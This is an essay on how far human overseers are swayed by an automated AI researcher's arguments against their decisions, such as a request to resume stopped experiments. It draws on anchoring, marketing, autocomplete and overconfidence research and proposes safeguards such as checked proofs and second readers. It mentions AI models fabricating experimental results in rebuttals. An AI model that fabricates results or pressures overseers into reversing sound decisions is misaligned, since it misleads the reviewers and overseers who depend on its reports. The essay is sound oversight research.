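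Inaccuracy is a common problem in AI-written rebuttals. According to *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), models trained directly on past reviews and rebuttals often fabricate experimental results. *Defend* (2026) found that commercial models given no extra guidance failed to produce rebuttals with correct and consistent claims, and that short hints from authors improved the results considerably.

Reviewers may miss such errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could identify some flaws, which supports having a second AI check the case.

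None of these studies measured how many researchers reversed a decision after an AI told them it was wrong. A conference could measure this by having an AI write the rebuttals for a set of rejected papers, some of which contained a planted flaw. The share of reviewers who changed their minds about the flawed papers would estimate *r*, the rate at which people give up sound decisions, and the share who changed their minds about good papers would estimate *w*, the rate at which they correct wrong ones.

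### When the AI is right and the expert is wrong

In mathematics and physics, people can often settle a dispute by checking the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and other tools, got 98% of the final answers right for an average of under $3 per problem.

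An overseer who disagrees with such a model about a calculation is therefore probably wrong. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and the overseer 95%, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 calculations, the model will be right and the overseer wrong in about 4.9, and the reverse will happen in about 1.9. Leaving aside the rare cases in which both are wrong, the overseer is right in 28% of the disputes. By the earlier inequality, listening to the AI can help even if the overseer gives up wrong answers less than half as often as right ones.

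But an expert can judge only a small part of a field this way. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. An overseer who can't redo a calculation would need a specialist, or a second model that works it out without seeing the first answer.

AI-written results can also contain mistakes that their developers miss. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Within a day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors (Retraction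 Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the first day's count includes only errors that somebody found quickly. A small slip, such as a plus instead of a minus, is easy to overlook in a long argument that otherwise reads well. A computer check of the proof would catch any such error that broke a step.

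### Why a computer-checked proof doesn't have to persuade anyone

To make a proof checkable by computer, a mathematician or an AI writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A confident tone, a long list of citations and the author's name have no effect on the program, although the author's name made research mathematicians more receptive to informal arguments.

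A proof that passes the check, unlike an impressive memo, is overwhelming evidence that the theorem is true, because a false theorem would almost never pass. This holds even if training rewarded the AI for winning approval. An overseer who gives up a mathematical claim only when the AI has a disproof that passes the check will have an *r* close to zero.

People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Suppose an automated researcher proves that a training method never makes a model less honest. If the formal definition of "less honest" describes something no model could be, the proof is valid but the overseer learns nothing about the method from it. The overseer has to read the theorem and its definitions carefully, but these are usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can examine them closely.

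### Why a choice of research direction has no such check

Calculations with definite answers come late in research. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into something they can calculate. An AI that is good at the calculations isn't necessarily good at the earlier stages. When Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

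Deciding whether to resume the stopped experiments involves the same kind of early judgement. It depends on how likely the training method is to work, what else the laboratory could do with the computing time, and how much harm a mistake would cause, so two researchers could agree on every result so far and still disagree about what to do next.

The most direct way to find out whether an idea is good is to try it, but that takes a long time. In the studies by Si and colleagues, reviewing a proposal took about half an hour and carrying it out took 103 hours. An idea the overseer turns down produces no result, and a disappointing result from an idea that is tried may mean only that one way of carrying it out failed.

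An overseer can still test parts of the dispute with experiments. If the concern is that test questions leaked into the training data, someone else can write new questions that the automated researcher has never seen, and the overseer can decide in advance how large a gain on them would justify resuming. The overseer can then rely on the measured gain instead of some of the AI's dozen reasons. The overseer must still judge whether the method deserves two days of computing time that another project also needs, and the AI's arguments can sway that judgement.

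## Whether experts know when they have been swayed

An overseer who restarts the experiments after reading the AI's memo knows they have changed their mind, but may be wrong about why. They might credit the reanalysis when the long list of citations had more effect. An overseer who keeps the experiments stopped might not notice that the memo has made them less sure. People who misread how they were influenced in the past will probably also misjudge how an AI will affect them next time, as the overconfidence hypothesis predicts.

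### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that an AI's arguments influence experts, that experts don't notice the influence, and that experts think they are harder to influence than other people.

To show that an AI influenced people, researchers need a control group or a record of what people thought beforehand. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for example, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed.

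To show that people don't notice being swayed, researchers must also ask them what affected their answers. If people deny an influence that the researchers measured, they either missed it or didn't want to admit it.

People who think others are easier to influence than they are can be right. Suppose ten colleagues read the same memo, nine move 1 point towards its conclusion, and the tenth moves 21. The average is 3 points, so nine of the ten would be right to say that the memo influenced them less than average. To show that such a belief is wrong, researchers have to measure how far the people who hold it moved.

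The narrower overconfidence hypothesis is that experts yield more often than they expect to. The most direct test would be to ask overseers how often they would reverse their decisions after hearing an AI's case, and then count how often they do. The studies below test parts of this hypothesis.

### Estate agents and a planted price

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether a listing price would affect how estate agents value a house, an experiment Plous describes in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent 20 minutes looking around one of two houses and received ten pages of information, including recent sales nearby. Everyone who saw the same house got the same pages, except that the researchers set the listing price at one of four levels, from about 12% below the official appraisal to about 12% above it. The table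 shows the agents' average estimates for the house appraised at $135,000.

| Listing price | Appraised value | Recommended selling price | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 | $123,818 |

The agents' estimates of the appraised value were $14,550 higher at the highest listing price than at the lowest, which is 49% of the $30,000 difference between those listing prices. Most of the rise came between the two lowest listing prices, which may be chance, since few agents saw each price. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports 67% for estate agents on a similar measure.

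When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for the three most important considerations behind their estimates, only one in ten mentioned the listing price. According to an account of the study on the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, 81% of the agents said the listing price had no effect on them. People with no background in property gave similar estimates, but only 63% of them said this.

The listing price probably influenced many of the agents who said it hadn't. If it had influenced only the other 19%, their estimates would have had to differ by about $77,000 ($14,550 ÷ 0.19) in response to a $30,000 difference in listing price.

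Some agents may have noticed the influence and kept quiet, since clients pay them for independent judgement. Taking a listing price into account can also be sensible, because it usually reflects what somebody thinks the house is worth. Still, this is the clearest example of professionals who were about as easy to sway as laypeople and less likely to admit it. The gap between 81% and 63% is imprecise with so few agents, and the study tested the effect of a planted number rather than an argument.

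But an automated researcher's memo will usually contain numbers. If it predicts that the training method will raise honesty scores by 30%, an overseer who would have guessed 5% without the memo might find this exaggerated and settle on 15%. They could truthfully say that they rejected the AI's estimate, even though it raised their own.

Having thought about a subject before doesn't seem to prevent anchoring either. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous asked more than 2,000 people to estimate the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some first had to say whether the chance was above or below 1%, while others did the same for 90% or 99%. Those given the high numbers made higher estimates, and familiarity with nuclear issues made no apparent difference.

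### What doctors believe about themselves and their colleagues

Research on drug marketing provides the best-known evidence that professionals think others are easier to influence than they are. Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 105 of the 117 first- and second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) in one internal medicine programme. While 61% said that the drug industry's promotions and contacts didn't influence what they prescribed, only 16% thought the same was true of other physicians. At least 45% must therefore have thought that the industry influenced other physicians but not themselves.

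The survey didn't measure prescribing, so it can't show that any resident was wrong. A doctor who ignores the gifts may correctly believe that many colleagues don't. But other research suggests that at least some were mistaken. Relias Media's *Samples effect residents' drug prescribing habits* describes a study in which access to free drug samples influenced what residents prescribed. The physicians in that study tended to underestimate how much they responded to marketing.

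Some residents in the survey also accepted gifts they considered inappropriate. All 13 who considered conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had accepted pens. Yet more than two thirds of the residents thought it appropriate for a medical institution to have rules about contact with the industry.

This could help a laboratory, because an overseer who sees no need for a second reader may still agree that colleagues need one, and so support a rule that covers everyone. Asking overseers to request a second reader whenever they feel at risk would probably work less well, because those who underestimate the risk wouldn't ask.

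### Influence through autocomplete

An AI can also influence people without making an argument. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University and elsewhere ran two experiments on autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

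In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions favourable to testing from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

Afterwards, the people who had used autocomplete were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who had written unaided. Autocomplete also shifted opinions more than the list did. About 30% of its users accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too.

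In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

Most participants who saw slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. The researchers told some participants before writing, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", the Cornell researcher Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

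This is good evidence that AI can influence members of the public without their noticing. It is less clear how the influence works or whether it lasts. People may have adjusted their stated opinions to match what they had just written, much as participants in the earlier debate experiment tended to move towards their assigned side. Alternatively, the AI's points may have come to mind more easily afterwards.

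An overseer's expertise should help more with a technical judgement than with an opinion about fracking. But many researchers now write with AI assistance. If the overseer drafts the reasons for stopping the experiments in an editor that keeps suggesting doubts about the decision, these suggestions could weaken their confidence before the automated researcher asks for a reversal.

### Confidence in wrong answers

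The right response to a request to resume experiments is often "I don't know yet", followed by a test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to AI makes people much less willing to say they don't know. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

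The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
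| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

Without AI or payment, people's average confidence was close to the percentage of questions they got right. With AI, it was about 66 points higher. The group with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

Under the payment rule, people should answer only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. Over six questions, the rates in the table imply an average loss of about 38 cents for people who could use AI and 8 cents for people who couldn't. Yet anyone who was 73.5% sure of an answer should have given it. On average, their mistake was overconfidence, which a reminder to answer only when confident wouldn't have fixed.

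Payment made people a little more careful. They asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.4 without payment, and got more answers right. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people still almost stopped declining to answer. Across all five experiments, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without AI and 1% to 8% with it.

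The result is so large partly because the AI was nearly always wrong. If an AI is usually right, high confidence in its answers is often justified. The participants also had little to compare the AI's answer with, whereas an overseer has data and knows the field. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. The closest parallel for an overseer is a claim from another field, where they must either accept a fluent answer or admit that they can't judge it.

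### Overrating one's own work

People may also overestimate how well they did with an AI's help. In the first study in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5 right.

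Participants in the second study could earn a bonus for accurate self-assessment, and the study added a group without AI. On average, people with ChatGPT got 13.3 questions right and estimated 17.1, while those without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by just under four questions, so these results don't suggest that using AI made self-assessment worse. Participants in the first study thought ChatGPT would have got nearly 18 right on its own, but it averaged 13.65. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores largely because they trusted the AI too much, rather than because they thought too highly of themselves.

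The first study is also the source of a widely repeated claim that people who know more about AI judge their own performance less accurately. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on evaluating AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant relationship with overestimation. Since people rated their own literacy, those who tend to think well of themselves may have scored high on both measures. The study provides little evidence that knowing about AI harms self-assessment, and none that it helps.

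Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong. It averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Participants were more confident in the right answer in about 62% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, compared with 50% expected by chance. An overseer with the same weakness would miss many mistakes if they double-checked only the decisions they felt unsure about.

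People may overestimate their performance with AI partly because they rarely test its reasoning. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. ChatGPT wasn't trying to change anyone's mind, so the study concerns self-assessment, not persuasion.

### Rejecting every suggestion and still changing course

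An expert might reply that they can tell when an AI's advice is bad. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence, because her "mind is active" and she doesn't feel bound by its comments.

Requarth accepts that a neuroscientist can tell when the science in a comment is wrong. But noticing a wrong suggestion is different from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has changed. When an AI points out a weakness in a draft, the writer starts thinking about that weakness, even if they reject the proposed fix, so they can turn down every suggestion and still end up working on different questions from the ones they started with.

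In the opening case, the overseer stopped the experiments because the test might be flawed. Suppose most of the automated researcher's memo discusses whether a promising method is worth two days of computing time. The overseer could reject all dozen of the memo's reasons and still come away thinking mainly about computing time. If the experiments need little of it, the overseer might then resume them without having settled whether the test works.

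The distinction makes sense, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The autocomplete experiments come closest, because opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. But those experiments measured people's opinions on an issue, not which questions they considered important. Several of Requarth's other examples concern a misleading number or unhelpful advice, such as the estate agents and the skilled mammogram readers who missed more of the difficult cancers when they used software. Requarth also says the law school study shows that knowledge of AI made people worse at judging themselves, but a correlation of 0.21 is not enough to support that claim.

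Requarth acknowledges that nobody has tracked scientists using AI in their own field to look for unnoticed changes in their thinking. A simpler experiment could test the argument about framing. Two groups of researchers would see the same results, and one group would also read an AI memo that dwells on cost. Everyone would then list the questions they wanted answered before the experiments resumed. If fewer people in the memo group asked whether the test was valid, the memo would have changed their framing. The experimenters could then ask that group whether the memo had affected their lists.

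### Whether science selects for resistance

Requarth also considers whether scientists really are different. Science may attract and keep people who are unusually hard to influence, and their training may make them better at noticing when they are being influenced. Requarth doubts that this would protect them completely, and thinks the burden of proof lies with any group that claims to be an exception.

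The experiments with researchers described earlier support both sides. Irrelevant neuroscience didn't impress neuroscience experts, but famous names swayed mathematicians, and reviewers' high ratings of AI-written proposals fell once other researchers had tried the ideas. So scientists resist some influences, particularly in their own field, but not all.

These experiments mostly tested how well researchers judged, not whether they knew what had affected their judgment. Choosing people who resist persuasion wouldn't necessarily produce a group that is good at noticing influence. A scientist who is seldom swayed may have had few chances to learn what being swayed feels like, and a record of spotting bad arguments could make them more confident when they fail to spot one.

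An overseer can ask a colleague for a second reading without first settling who bears the burden of proof. The request wastes some of the colleague's time if the AI can't sway the overseer, but an overseer who wrongly assumes that it can't may resume an experiment that should have stayed stopped.

### Warnings and demonstrations

Telling people about an influence often fails to protect them. The warnings about biased autocomplete didn't help, and Requarth describes a similar result from 1997. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that gave feedback after each round. The researchers repeatedly told some players in advance that the praise they would receive had nothing to do with how they were doing, but these players still rated their own performance higher than players who received neutral feedback did.

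Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, had more success when they showed people that deceptive persuasion had already fooled them, which made them more resistant to it. The illusion in the title is the belief that such persuasion works only on others. A general warning may not change that belief, because someone can agree that an AI is biased and still assume it will mislead only less careful people.

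The demonstration may have worked where the warnings about autocomplete didn't because it showed people that an AI had changed their own answers, rather than just telling them that it was biased. But the studies also differed in many other ways.

For numbers, Plous suggests imagining a value equally extreme in the opposite direction. An overseer who reads a memo predicting that a method will raise honesty scores by 30% could first work out what they would expect if the memo had predicted a large fall. This may not remove the anchor's effect completely, but the overseer doesn't need to feel influenced to do it.

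A laboratory could also show overseers how well they predict their own susceptibility to persuasion. It would take old disputes in which later evidence showed who was right and have an AI argue against the sound decisions. Before reading the arguments, each overseer would predict how often they would give in. Suppose an overseer expects to give up 5% of sound decisions but gives up 4 out of 20. If the 5% estimate were correct and the cases were independent, a result at least that bad would occur less than 2% of the time. The laboratory would also have to include disputes in which the AI was right, or an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting every AI argument.
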